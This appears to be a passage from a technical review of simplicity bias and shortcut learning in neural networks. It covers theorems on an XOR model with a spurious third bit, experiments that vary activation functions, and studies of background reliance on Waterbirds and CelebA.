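The theorems about slabs describe either the first few steps of training or its end point. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a network from its random start to the time when it would have learned the harder feature if no easier one had been present. Each input has d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits, y = −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when they differ. The third bit equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples, and the other bits are noise. Here λ is the fraction of exceptions, the reverse of its meaning in Qiu and colleagues' work.

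The two features are almost equally predictive. XOR is always right and the third bit is right slightly less often, so the optimal classifier uses only XOR, and a network that relies on the third bit is suboptimal.

Two ReLU layers without bias terms can compute either feature. The third bit needs two units, and XOR needs four:

½ · ( σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂) )

Each unit starts with a random input weight vector of length θ and an output weight a equal to θ or −θ. Training uses stochastic gradient descent on both layers with logistic loss and fresh examples in every batch.

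In the first phase, each unit's weight on the third bit comes to have the same sign as a. As long as the outputs are small, each step changes this weight by about η·a·(½ − λ), where η is the learning rate, so a weight that started with the opposite sign soon crosses zero. With 100 bits, a learning rate of 0.05 and 10% exceptions, a typical weight starts at a magnitude of about 0.1θ and moves by 0.02θ per step, so it reaches zero in about five steps.

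During the second phase, the linear feature grows exponentially. Once the signs agree, a larger output weight speeds up the growth of the weight on the third bit, and the reverse is also true. The XOR weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but from a much weaker start. Neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label by itself, so a unit receives a push towards XOR only from examples in which the first two bits decide whether the unit is active. Initially this holds for about 11% of examples when there are 100 bits, and the resulting push is about ten times weaker than the one towards the third bit. The ratio grows as √d, much as it did for the slab. (The numbers for 100 bits are calculated from the paper's formulas.)

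By the end of this phase, which lasts only about log(log d)/η steps, the network classifies almost every input by its third bit. The outputs are large enough by then to affect the gradients, and this begins the third and longest phase. Examples that follow the shortcut have a margin of about +γ and exceptions a margin of about −γ, where γ is an average of the squared weights on the third bit. The weight w₃ on that bit now changes by roughly

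η · w₃ · (1 − λ − ψ(γ)), with ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

so its growth slows as γ increases.

The XOR weights' growth slows far more, partly because most examples already have a large positive margin and contribute almost no gradient. The XOR weights also grow only through the first two bits' effect on whether a unit is active, and the units now depend so heavily on the third bit that the first two rarely determine this. LaBonte and Muthukumar bound the growth rate of the XOR weights by a quantity that shrinks like e^(−γ).

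They prove that, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on inputs where the third bit agrees with the label and to 0 on inputs where it doesn't. This holds at the time when the same kind of network would have learned XOR alone. By the measures used for synthetic vectors, the network's reliance on the shortcut is +1 and the optimal classifier's is −1, so the shortcut bias is 2, the largest possible value.

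The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so exceptions must become rarer as inputs get longer. Only the third phase needs this condition, which keeps the weight on the third bit growing until the end. Training still includes exceptions because the batches are large. At the simulations' batch size of 5,000, a 10% exception rate would give about 500 exceptions per batch. But the exceptions' combined effect is too small to change the outcome in the time that the theorem covers.

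### When the exceptions are common enough

If λ stays constant, the linear feature eventually stops growing. The formula for w₃ reaches zero when ψ(γ) = 1 − λ, or γ = log((1 − λ)/λ). This is the log-odds of the label given the third bit, which is the best output for a network whose only input is that bit. Training can overshoot this value. The exceptions then pull the weight on the third bit back down and suppress XOR less.

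LaBonte and Muthukumar studied this case with simulations and a simplified calculation, and call the evidence preliminary. With 100 bits and ten hidden units, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps if exceptions were common enough. The network then classified both groups well. Some units had large weights on the XOR bits and small ones on the third bit, while others had the opposite, so the shortcut remained in the network.

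The calculation follows a single unit. It assumes that the shortcut has already reached its resting value γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ) and ignores the effect of XOR on the margins until XOR catches up. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ*. The table uses this formula with an initial XOR weight of 0.001. Dividing the time by the learning rate gives the number of steps.

| Share of exceptions | Resting margin of the shortcut | Growth rate of XOR | Time until XOR catches up |
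|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 571 |

As the share of exceptions approaches zero, the time grows without bound. When both features are perfect, this calculation doesn't predict that the network will ever learn XOR.

The resting margin also explains why the push towards the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size in the calculation by Qiu and colleagues. At that margin, the loss has a slope of λ on examples that follow the shortcut and 1 − λ on exceptions, so the average slope is 2λ(1 − λ). Dividing this by the slope at the start of training, which is ½ on every example, gives 4λ(1 − λ).

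### Functions of bits

XOR is a parity of two bits. Qiu and colleagues used larger parities and also staircases. A staircase adds up products of increasing length, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and takes the sign of the sum. A network can start learning a staircase from its first bit. In this example, x₁ alone matches the staircase on 75% of inputs. A parity of three bits is nonlinear, like this staircase, but no single bit predicts its value better than chance.

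LaBonte and Muthukumar's results support most of what Qiu and colleagues had observed. The easier the simple feature, the later the network learns the core feature, and it keeps the simple feature even after learning the core one. The separate groups of units that Qiu and colleagues saw also appeared in the XOR simulations, but the theorem doesn't establish that such groups form. In the setting it covers, every hidden unit comes to depend mainly on the third bit.

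Paren's parity experiments measured how complex a feature a network can learn when no competing feature is present. Given 8,000 examples, three-layer ReLU networks reliably learned parity blocks of up to 16 bits, and with 80,000 examples, blocks of up to 22. A network that relies on a shortcut instead of a longer block may therefore have been unable to learn that block from the same amount of data even without the shortcut. Shah and colleagues ruled this out for slabs by training on the slabs alone.

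For transformers, the number of training steps mattered as much as the amount of data. With 18 bits and a fixed number of steps, a transformer fitted 88.9% of 8,000 training examples but only 50.6% of 80,000. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the parity perfectly from 80,000 examples.

### Description length and the amount of data

The description-length theory of Marty and colleagues predicts that, given more data, a network will switch from a simple feature to a complex one that predicts with fewer errors, though the complex one isn't always the feature people want. They tested the theory on handwritten digits, with the task of telling whether each digit was below 5. The digit's colour was a simple, unreliable cue. Each picture also came from one of several data sources and had a pattern of pixels at its edge, drawn from that source's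 set. A network that memorized which patterns belonged to which source could correct for the unreliable colour and predict the training labels better than from the digit alone, but it would fail on pictures from a new source. The theory predicts that a learner will rely on colour when data are scarce, then on the digit as data increase, and then on the patterns. Larger sets of patterns take more bits to describe, so the switch to patterns needs more data.

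The theory and the XOR calculation agree fairly well on the effect of rarer exceptions. If their share falls from 10% to 1%, the number of examples needed to justify the complex rule rises by a factor of 5.8. In the idealized XOR dynamics, the time until XOR catches up rises by a factor of 4.6. The similarity has a simple reason. Both depend on how much a network can still reduce its loss after it has learned everything the shortcut offers. (Neither paper makes this comparison.)

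The theory works less well if description length means the length of the shortest description of any kind. For example, suppose a perfect parity over half of 12 bits competes with a parity over half of 8 bits that is right 85% of the time. There are 924 ways to choose half of 12 bits and 70 ways to choose half of 8, so the perfect parity takes less than 4 extra bits to describe. It saves 0.61 bits per example, which would make it the better choice after about six examples. Paren's networks reliably chose the better of two such features only with 80,000 examples or more.

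Marty and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the description length depend on the learner, since a learning algorithm may express some rules more briefly than others. They estimate it by prequential coding, in which the learner predicts each new example from the earlier ones and its errors add to the description length. A parity has a long description under this measure because networks need many examples before they can predict it. The theory then predicts which feature a learner will rely on from how hard each is to learn, but it doesn't explain why parities are hard for networks. It also has no term for training time, which limited Paren's transformers.

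### A game between two subnetworks

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) model the competition between features as a game among the training examples. Each example can push the network towards the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is higher if its push matches the average push of the batch. They conclude that gradient descent on the whole dataset mainly trains the part of the network that detects the shortcut, while gradient descent on small random batches mainly trains the part that detects the core feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

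The analysis assumes that two separate subnetworks, one for each feature, already exist early in training. The XOR theorem describes a case where this is false. After the second phase, no unit depends mainly on XOR, so examples have no core subnetwork to strengthen. The two results don't directly conflict over batch size, since the XOR theorem requires very large batches. But the game doesn't model whether any units turn towards the core feature, which decides the outcome in the XOR setting.

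### Whether "simple" means more than "learned first"

As with availability, networks would prefer simple features by definition if "simple" meant only "learned early". Most of these studies avoid this problem by choosing a measure of simplicity before any training.

| Work | What makes a feature simple | Independent of what a network learns |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Few linear pieces | Yes |
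| Morwani and colleagues, theorems | A straight boundary separates the classes | Yes |
| Morwani and colleagues, photographs | Few directions determine the trained network's output | No |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Linear instead of quadratic in the bits | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | A less complex Boolean function | Yes |
| Paren | A short block of bits | Yes |
| Marty and colleagues | Few bits to describe, for a given learner | Partly |
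| Li, Gai and Zhang | The trained model wrongly follows it more than the core feature | No |

The last definition is the most circular. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that a shortcut exists whenever a model gets some examples wrong and others right, but this follows almost directly from defining shortcuts by the model's errors.

An independent measure can still predict well only because it correlates with something else. For slabs, the number of linear pieces correlates with how strongly basic statistics of the coordinate relate to the label. The average of a linear coordinate differs between the classes. The average of a symmetric slab coordinate doesn't, but the average of its square does, and this difference shrinks as slabs are added. If the slabs are evenly spaced between −1 and 1 and each class is split equally among its slabs, the difference is 1 for three slabs, 0.42 for five and 0.26 for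 seven. Shah's networks preferred the 5-slab to the 7-slab, which both the number of pieces and the difference in average squares would predict.

An uneven 3-slab would help distinguish the effect of a feature's correlation with the label from that of its number of linear pieces. Suppose the outer class falls at +1 nine times out of ten and at −1 otherwise. The feature still needs two linear pieces, but the initial gradient on its weight is now about 40% of the gradient on a linear coordinate's weight, compared with about 6% for the symmetric slab in 50 dimensions. If networks then began to use the slab, that would indicate that correlation matters more than the number of pieces. Staircase functions also suggest that correlation matters more, because a network can find one through its first bit even though the whole function is as nonlinear as a parity.

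## Experiments that change the activation function

These experiments keep the data and training fixed and change the network's activation function, whereas experiments with slabs and parities vary the complexity of the features in a fixed network. Researchers have changed the activation function in untrained networks, in networks trained on data with two competing cues, and in large image models. The change can affect which cue a network uses, but networks without ReLUs often rely on the simple cue too.

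### The functions that untrained networks compute

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks. They drew random weights and biases for small fully connected networks with two inputs, then evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid. The outputs form a greyscale picture of the function the network computes.

The complexity of each picture was measured in three ways. The first measure splits the picture into waves and averages their frequencies, weighted by amplitude. For example, a picture made of a wave of amplitude 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of amplitude 1 at frequency 9 has a complexity of (3·1 + 1·9)/4 = 3. The second does the same with polynomials, using their order in place of frequency. The third rounds the outputs to ten levels, compresses them with Lempel–Ziv and counts the entries in the resulting dictionary. The three measures agreed closely.

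Almost every random ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth, width or weight size. GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU, gave slightly more complex functions as depth or weight size grew. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also kept complexity low, whichever activation function the network used.

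Weight size matters for tanh because it determines which part of the curve a unit uses. When the weights are small enough to keep the input to tanh between −0.1 and 0.1, the function is almost a straight line. If the weights are 50 times larger, the same data produce values from −5 to 5, and the unit behaves almost like a switch. For a ReLU unit, doubling the weights and bias doubles the output and leaves the shape of the function unchanged.

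Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, analyse the effect of depth in very wide random networks whose signals have a variance of 1 at every layer. Without bias terms, each layer multiplies the mean squared difference between the signals for two nearly identical inputs by

E[σ′(Z)²] / E[σ(Z)²]

where σ is the activation function, σ′ its slope and Z a standard Gaussian number. Below 1, deep networks approach a constant function. Above 1, small differences grow exponentially with depth. ReLU is exactly at 1, where the function becomes nearly constant but keeps isolated spikes.

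| Activation | Factor per layer | After 20 layers | Effect of larger weights in random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | Almost none |
| GELU | 1.07 | 4 | Slight rise in complexity |
| Tanh | 1.18 | 26 | Steep rise in complexity |

The factors for GELU and tanh are calculated here from the formula. Di Lillo and colleagues list GELU's factor as below 1, but the formula gives a value slightly above 1, which better fits the small increase with depth in the simulations.

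Low complexity in a deep random ReLU network therefore partly means that its output hardly depends on the input. This isn't yet a preference for one feature over another, because an untrained network has no labels to predict.

### A band of colour against a digit

To connect random networks to shortcut learning, Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with a uniform band of pixels attached. The target was a number between 0 and 1 that rose with both the digit's value and the band's intensity, which they call its colour. The colour was random in 3% of the training examples, so the digit was slightly more predictive. They then tested the networks on one set with random colours and another with random digits.

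The networks had two layers and tanh, Gaussian or sine units. A constant α, the prefactor, multiplied the input to every activation function, so each layer computed φ(α(Wx + b)). With small prefactors, the networks relied on colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate prefactor. The networks' complexity before training rose with the prefactor, so Teney and colleagues conclude that a network does best on the digit when the complexity it is biased towards matches that of the digit task.

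A similar pattern appeared on a task without a shortcut, in which the label depended on the remainder of a sum. ReLU networks generalized only on the lowest-frequency of the task's three versions. Networks with some other activations solved all three versions when the prefactor was right, and the best prefactor grew with the frequency of the target. Networks with others failed at every prefactor, so complexity alone doesn't predict what a network will learn.

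The colour and digit scores in this experiment are "accuracies", defined as 1 minus the average absolute error, and the paper treats 0.5 as chance. But on ten evenly spaced targets from 0 to 1, a network that always answered 0.5 would score about 0.72, and one that followed only a random colour would score about 0.63. A network could therefore get a moderately high digit score while ignoring the digit.

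### Learning an activation function

Choosing among familiar activation functions tests only a few possible shapes. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an algorithm to find the shape. The activation function is defined by its values at about 50 evenly spaced points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. This allows smooth curves, waves and sudden jumps.

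The algorithm's inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the current activation function. The outer loop then adjusts the heights to reduce the trained network's loss on separate validation data. After many rounds, the researchers fix the activation function and use it to train new networks from scratch. The activation function is therefore tuned to the validation data, but the new networks train only on the ordinary training set.

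On standard image classification, this search hardly improved on ReLU. It produced a curve much like GELU when it started from a ReLU, and a wave-like function that worked about as well when it started from zero. Two very different activation functions can reach similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but this is little evidence about whether their networks use the same features.

### Steering networks between digits and photographs

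The collages that Shah and colleagues introduced make the difference visible, because a digit and a photograph each predict the label. Teney and colleagues used a version with all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained networks with a single hidden layer of 32 units. The researchers learned two activation functions on the same ambiguous training set, but used different validation data for each. In one validation set, only the digit predicted the label and the photograph came from a random class, while in the other only the photograph predicted it.

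ReLU networks relied entirely on the digits, and their accuracy on the photographs was 10%, which is chance. The activation function learned for photographs raised that accuracy, while the one learned for digits led networks to favour the digits. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't give the numbers. It does report that accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on CIFAR-10 without a competing digit.

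Changes in accuracy during training explain part of this shortfall. Networks with the activation function learned for photographs used the photographs more during training than ReLU networks did, but with enough further training they came to rely mainly on the simpler features. Teney and colleagues therefore claim that activation functions can "steer" learning towards particular features, but do not completely avoid shortcut learning.

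The final accuracies therefore depend heavily on when training stops. The paper's general procedure is to keep the version of the network with the best validation accuracy. If the photograph alone predicts the label in the validation data, this choice also favours reliance on the photograph, whatever the activation function. The description of the collage experiment doesn't specify which validation data determined the stopping point for the ReLU networks. The different training paths are better evidence for an effect of the activation function than the final accuracies are.

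The effect was clearer with spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. The researchers mention this limit only for the learned activation functions, so the ReLU networks may have trained without it. The training paths differed less when the researchers replaced the CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers.

The search for activation functions used data in which only the photograph predicted the label. The experiment therefore shows that some activation functions lead a network to rely on the photographs, but not that such functions can be found from the ambiguous data.

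### How ReLU and tanh units divide up the inputs

Changing the activation function changes what individual units learn, even when every network solves the task. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer on four clusters of points, two in each class. Tanh units mostly learned the difference between the classes. ReLU units varied, and some learned to distinguish clusters within a class.

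The slope of the activation function explains why, because each training example changes a unit's weights in proportion to the slope at the unit's current input. Suppose a tanh unit has an input of 2 from one cluster and 0 from another in the same class. The slopes are about 0.07 and 1, so the second cluster affects the weights about 14 times as strongly, and the difference between the two inputs shrinks. If a ReLU unit has inputs of 2 and −0.5 from the two clusters, only the first cluster affects the weights, and the difference grows.

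Li and colleagues proved that ReLU units average the clusters of a class, but their proof assumes very small initial weights, among other conditions. The tanh result also depends on the noise level, since tanh units behaved more like ReLU units when the training data was noisier.

Alleman and colleagues also decoded groupings of the clusters that the networks had not learned to report. Decoding these groupings became easier during training in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks. A ReLU network may therefore keep more information about a feature it doesn't need, without using that feature for its answer.

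Some harder features depend on a part of the activation function that tanh lacks. Near zero, tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3, which has no squared term. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) links the missing term to the poor generalization of tanh networks on modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder. Networks with quadratic or ReLU units generalized well with suitable weight decay. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks with ReLU, GELU, Swish or quadratic units learned the same underlying solution to modular arithmetic under identical training, but tanh networks didn't.

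The same reasoning applies to the 3-slab feature, whose outer positions, −1 and +1, belong to the same class. A tanh network without bias terms can compute only odd functions, which give opposite outputs at these positions, so it can't learn the slab at all. A ReLU network can, because half of its activation function is an absolute value. In a contest with a linear feature, then, the ReLU makes the harder feature more available than tanh does. (This comparison is a deduction, and bias terms would give tanh networks a way to learn the slab too.)

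The ranking can also reverse when there are no labels. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) studies networks that learn to reproduce their inputs. Given enough data, networks with tanh or sigmoid units partly recover a hidden direction that linear and ReLU networks miss. None of these studies trains a network on two features that predict the same label, so they show what a network can learn with each activation function, but not which of two equally predictive features it would rely on.

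### Simplicity measured by image frequency

Grids of inputs are impractical for large image models, so Teney and colleagues compared trained networks by total variation, which adds up how much the output rises and falls along straight paths between training examples. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, object that a simple function with large outputs can score as high on this measure as a complex one. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles its total variation without changing its decisions.

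One proposed measure of simplicity bias is based on the frequencies in an image. It splits two pictures from different classes into low, middle and high frequencies, then gradually mixes one band of the second picture into the first. The network's sensitivity to that band is the total change in its output, relative to how far apart the pictures are in the band. The measure is the sensitivity to low frequencies divided by the sensitivity to high ones, so the overall size of the outputs cancels.

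Chang and colleagues applied this measure to CLIP, a family of image models trained to match pictures with captions. They replaced the ReLUs with smoother curves, then trained the models further on CIFAR-10. The curves are controlled by a parameter β, which equals 1 for an ordinary ReLU.

| Model | β | Sensitivity to low frequencies | Sensitivity to high frequencies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
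| ResNet-50 | 1 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 3.25 | 1.45 | 2.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 3.22 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| ResNet-101 | 1 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.8 | 4.43 | 7.69 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.6 | 4.03 | 3.00 | 1.34 |

Smoother activations made both models less sensitive to fine detail, although the change was uneven in ResNet-101. Total variation barely changed, staying at 0.31 or 0.32 in ResNet-50. The ordinary ReLU therefore gave a weaker simplicity bias than the smoother activations by the frequency measure. The two models also differed more from each other with ordinary ReLUs than ResNet-50 did between the lowest and highest β.

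This is compatible with the results on random networks, because the two studies measure different kinds of frequency. *Neural Redshift* measures how often a network's output changes as its input moves, whereas the CLIP experiment measures how fine the relevant patterns in the image are. A linear classifier that responds only to a fine checkerboard pattern would be as simple as possible by the first measure and very complex by the second. The opposite would be true of a classifier that computes the exclusive-or of the brightness of a picture's two halves, since it uses only coarse information but needs a nonlinear rule.

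The CLIP models had also learned their features with ordinary ReLUs before the swap, and they were trained for only ten more epochs at a small learning rate. The experiment shows how smoothing changes an existing network's sensitivity, but it doesn't test which of two equally predictive cues a network would learn from the start.

### What else changes with the activation function

Changing the activation function usually also changes the sizes of the signals and gradients, even when the initial weights are the same, as in the comparison of linear, ReLU and tanh units on synthetic vectors. If the initial weights were adjusted to equalize the signals, the networks would differ in their initial weights as well as their activation function.

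The prefactor α also changes the effective learning rate, although Teney and colleagues introduced it to change the scale without side effects on optimization. A unit's effective weights are αW. They trained with Adam, whose step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so each step moves αW by α times the learning rate. A prefactor of 4 is therefore roughly equivalent to making both the initial weights and the steps four times larger. The paper gives a single learning rate for the digit and colour experiment, so the shift from colour to digit could come from the change in initial weights or the change in step size. In the 2025 paper's experiments on tabular data, Teney and colleagues divided the learning rate by the prefactor, which largely corrects the step size but not the initial scale.

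The size of the initial weights can affect what ReLU networks learn too. When Teney and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a photograph from pixel coordinates, ReLU networks with different initial weight sizes learned visibly different functions, although weight size had made no difference before training. They attribute this to difficulties in optimization. In other preliminary tests, they trained ReLU networks on high-frequency waves, then on lower-frequency ones. The high frequencies disappeared after enough training, so starting from a complex function had no permanent effect.

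Tuning can bias these comparisons in either direction. In the experiments with learned activation functions, Teney and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and optimizer for ReLU networks and reused these settings for the others, which gives ReLU an advantage. The learned functions also had an advantage, because the search fitted them to the task and the researchers kept the best of several attempts. Keeping the best attempt explains little of the gain on one regression task with pictures of clothing, where accuracy was 53.1% with ReLU, 56.6% on average over the attempts and 57.2% with the best one. There is no such breakdown for the collages.

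These confounds make it hard to say how much of a preference an activation function causes, but the collages are good evidence that it can change which cue a network uses for at least part of training. The evidence that ReLU is the only source of the preference is much weaker. Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks also followed colour when their prefactor was small, and tanh networks preferred the larger feature in the vector experiments. Networks returned to simpler features even with the activation function learned for photographs.

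## Natural images and remedies: what the preference explains about shortcut learning

Two features of a photograph rarely predict its label equally well, so a network that relies on the background may be using the better predictor. To show that availability plays a part, an experimenter has to find that the network relies on the background more than its predictivity justifies. Hermann and colleagues found such excess reliance on the unwanted feature in tests on composite pictures of birds and on portraits, but some of the excess may come from the difficulty of recognizing birds.

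### Birds against backgrounds

The Waterbirds dataset consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, so an experimenter can choose how often the background matches the bird. Hermann and colleagues drew training sets of 1,200 pictures in which the bird had a predictivity of 0.99, and varied the predictivity of the background. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and tested it on 1,000 congruent and 1,000 incongruent probes.

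As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose sharply on congruent probes and fell sharply on incongruent ones. The accuracy of a statistically optimal classifier changed much less. The same pattern appeared in CelebA, where the network had to predict whether a face had the label "attractive" and the unwanted feature was a smile. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't give the numbers. CelebA is also the weaker test, because a smile may affect whether people find a face attractive, which would make it part of the core feature.

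Hermann and colleagues infer from the gap between the network and the optimal classifier that the background is more available than the bird. The background's greater availability therefore can't also explain the gap.

The optimal classifier may also be too strict a standard. A classifier that always knows which bird and background a picture shows should follow the bird whenever the bird is more predictive, but a network has to recognize both from pixels and makes mistakes. Results from Kirichenko and colleagues give an idea of how much these mistakes matter. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst.

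| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, natural backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

A classifier that recognized every bird would do equally well in the first two rows, so the 18-point drop between them reflects more reliance on the background than the labels justify. But the network trained on 95% matching backgrounds misclassified about 6% of the birds in its worst group even against plain grey. For that network, the background is about as reliable as its own recognition of the bird, so some of the drop may come from reasonable use of the background.

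Bird and background are equally predictive only in the last row, where the network followed the background on 61.6% of the pictures in its worst group. The preference was strong but not absolute. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output for a composite picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A mismatched background therefore overrides the bird whenever its contribution to that sum is larger than the bird's.

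The effect can be much smaller in ordinary photographs than in images assembled to produce it. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new output layer for nine broad classes of object. The network correctly classified 92% of objects against black backgrounds and 86% against random ones.

### Making the background less available

Hermann and colleagues reduced the circularity by changing background properties they had chosen beforehand, while keeping the labels and their correlations the same. They used eight species of bird per class and tested the networks on 400 incongruent images, with at least 500 training runs for each type of change. The last column of the table lists side effects that follow from how the changes work. The paper doesn't measure them.

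| Change | Range | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Larger bird | 5% to 95% in size | Shows the bird in more detail |
| Removing background patches | 1 to 8 cells of a 3 × 3 grid | Leaves little scenery to identify at the upper end |
| Removing background colour | Colour or greyscale | Removes some evidence of water or vegetation |
| Blurring the background | Cutoff from 224 down to 2 cycles per image | Makes the scenery unrecognizable at the lower end |
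| Adding uniform noise | Amplitude from 0 to 255 | Hides the scenery at the upper end |
| Adding Perlin noise, which forms cloudy patches | Several intensities | Hides the scenery at the upper end |

All of these changes made the networks rely more on the bird. Size and coarse colour had already mattered in the generated images, so those results also hold for more natural pictures.

The stronger changes to the images are limited as evidence because they can also remove information, whereas amplifying a latent in the vector experiments left all of its information intact. A heavily blurred lake may no longer be recognizable as a lake, and a classifier should then use it less, even though the image is still labelled "water". Milder changes, such as removing colour, are better evidence. People can usually tell a lake from a forest in a greyscale photograph, so the effect of removing colour is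 harder to attribute to lost information.

Another comparison helps show whether an object's size matters during training or only when the network sees the test picture, which the experiments on size had left open. Hermann and colleagues trained one network with birds at 40% size and another with birds at 80%, then mapped which regions of the same probe pictures most affected each network's answers. The first network depended mainly on the background and the second on the bird, so the size of the birds in training had changed what the network learned. The maps cover only a few example pictures and don't measure reliance.

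The same manipulations also affected an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 in which Hermann and colleagues trained only the output layer, a linear classifier. The effect therefore didn't require hidden units to turn towards the background during this training. The output layer receives 2,048 features, more than the 800 to 1,200 training pictures, so many settings of its weights would fit the labels. As in the linear models, the scale of the background in those features could then affect which setting training reaches. Hermann and colleagues report that pretraining helped and could change how available a feature was.

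### Availability as alignment with the kernel

Lim and colleagues propose a measure of availability for real photographs. It uses the empirical neural tangent kernel, which they compute from the actual network as it trains. Let K be the table of kernel similarities between n pictures, and let g be a list of labels, +1 or −1, that some feature assigns to them. The availability of the labelling is

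A = gᵀKg / (|g|² · ‖K‖)

where |g|² equals n and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of K. The term gᵀKg adds up the similarities of all pairs of pictures, with a minus sign if their labels differ. A labelling therefore scores high if pictures with the same label are similar under the kernel. In the kernel regime, networks learn such labellings faster.

A made-up example has four pictures, one for each combination of bird and background. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to the picture with the same background, 0.2 to the picture with the same bird, and 0 to the picture that shares neither. The availability is then 0.59 for the background and 0.25 for the bird.

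Lim and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to measure availability on 500 random training pictures from Waterbirds and from CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair. They compared the true labels with a "shortcut labelling". To make it, they divided the pictures into groups and gave each group the label that the trained network gave to most of the group's test pictures. In both datasets, the shortcut labelling was more available than the true labels.

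| Bird and background | Share classified as waterbird |
|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 92.7% |
| Waterbird over land | 47.2% |
| Landbird over water | 24.0% |
| Landbird over land | 0.6% |

The shortcut labelling for Waterbirds therefore counts a picture as positive only if it shows a waterbird over water, which differs from labelling by background. The network's answers matched the background on 53% of the waterbirds over land but on only 24% of the landbirds over water, so they mostly matched the bird when the two conflicted. Across all the test pictures, its answers matched the shortcut labelling about 83% of the time and the true labels about 82% of the time.

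The two labellings differ only on waterbirds over land, which make up 1.3% of the training data, or six or seven pictures in a sample of 500. The measured difference in availability was correspondingly small. After 1,000 updates with cross-entropy, it was 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 over five runs. It was clearer with squared loss, at 0.018 with a spread of 0.008, and about the same with margin control. These results agree with the theory of Lim and colleagues, but they are weak evidence that the background itself was more available than the bird.

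A test with patches is more convincing, because Lim and colleagues fixed the labelling in advance. They used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, and put a patch in the corner of 95% of the pictures in the first class and 5% in the second. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels made it more available to a two-layer ReLU network without changing its predictivity. However, the networks in their digit experiments matched the shortcut better than the true labels only early in training, so availability indicated what they learned first but not what they relied on in the end.

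The measure also depends on predictivity. When Lim and colleagues made a shortcut agree with the true labels more often, its measured availability rose. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that when background and bird usually agree, pictures with the same background also tend to show the same kind of bird, so similarity that comes from the bird counts towards the background's score. Hermann and colleagues had made the same objection to *Gradient Starvation*.

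Pretraining also affects which feature a network relies on. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which most cats were dark and most dogs were light. In a network that started from random weights, the shortcut labelling was more available than the true labelling both early and late in training, and the network depended on the shortcut. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, the true labelling was more available throughout, and the network relied more on it.

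Lim and colleagues also report a case where the measure fails. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on Waterbirds with the birds 40% smaller. The network's final predictions were closer to the background labels than to the true labels, but the background labels had lower availability. Early in training, the network classified every picture as a landbird, which is correct for 78% of the training data. The true labels are closer to this constant prediction than the background labels are, so they had higher availability.

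The example with four pictures shows how this can happen. Giving all four the same label yields an availability of 0.76, higher than for either bird or background, because every similarity then counts as positive. Removing this constant part from both the labels and the kernel might improve the measure, and would also show whether the results on Waterbirds and CelebA depend on unequal class sizes.

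### Removing the shortcut or its correlation

Shrinking, blurring or masking the background is a remedy as well as an experiment. It can work even when the background and the object are both perfectly predictive, because it doesn't need training pictures in which they indicate different labels. But the shortcut has to be known and separable from the object. The main risk is that the network comes to rely on another shortcut, as it did on scale when Scimeca and colleagues made colour uninformative.

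Rebalancing the groups removes the correlation without changing the pictures. If half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds appear over water, the background alone does not predict the label. In the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, raising the share of exceptions from 10% to 50% eliminates the initial push towards the shortcut. They suggest that this is how balancing improves accuracy on minority groups.

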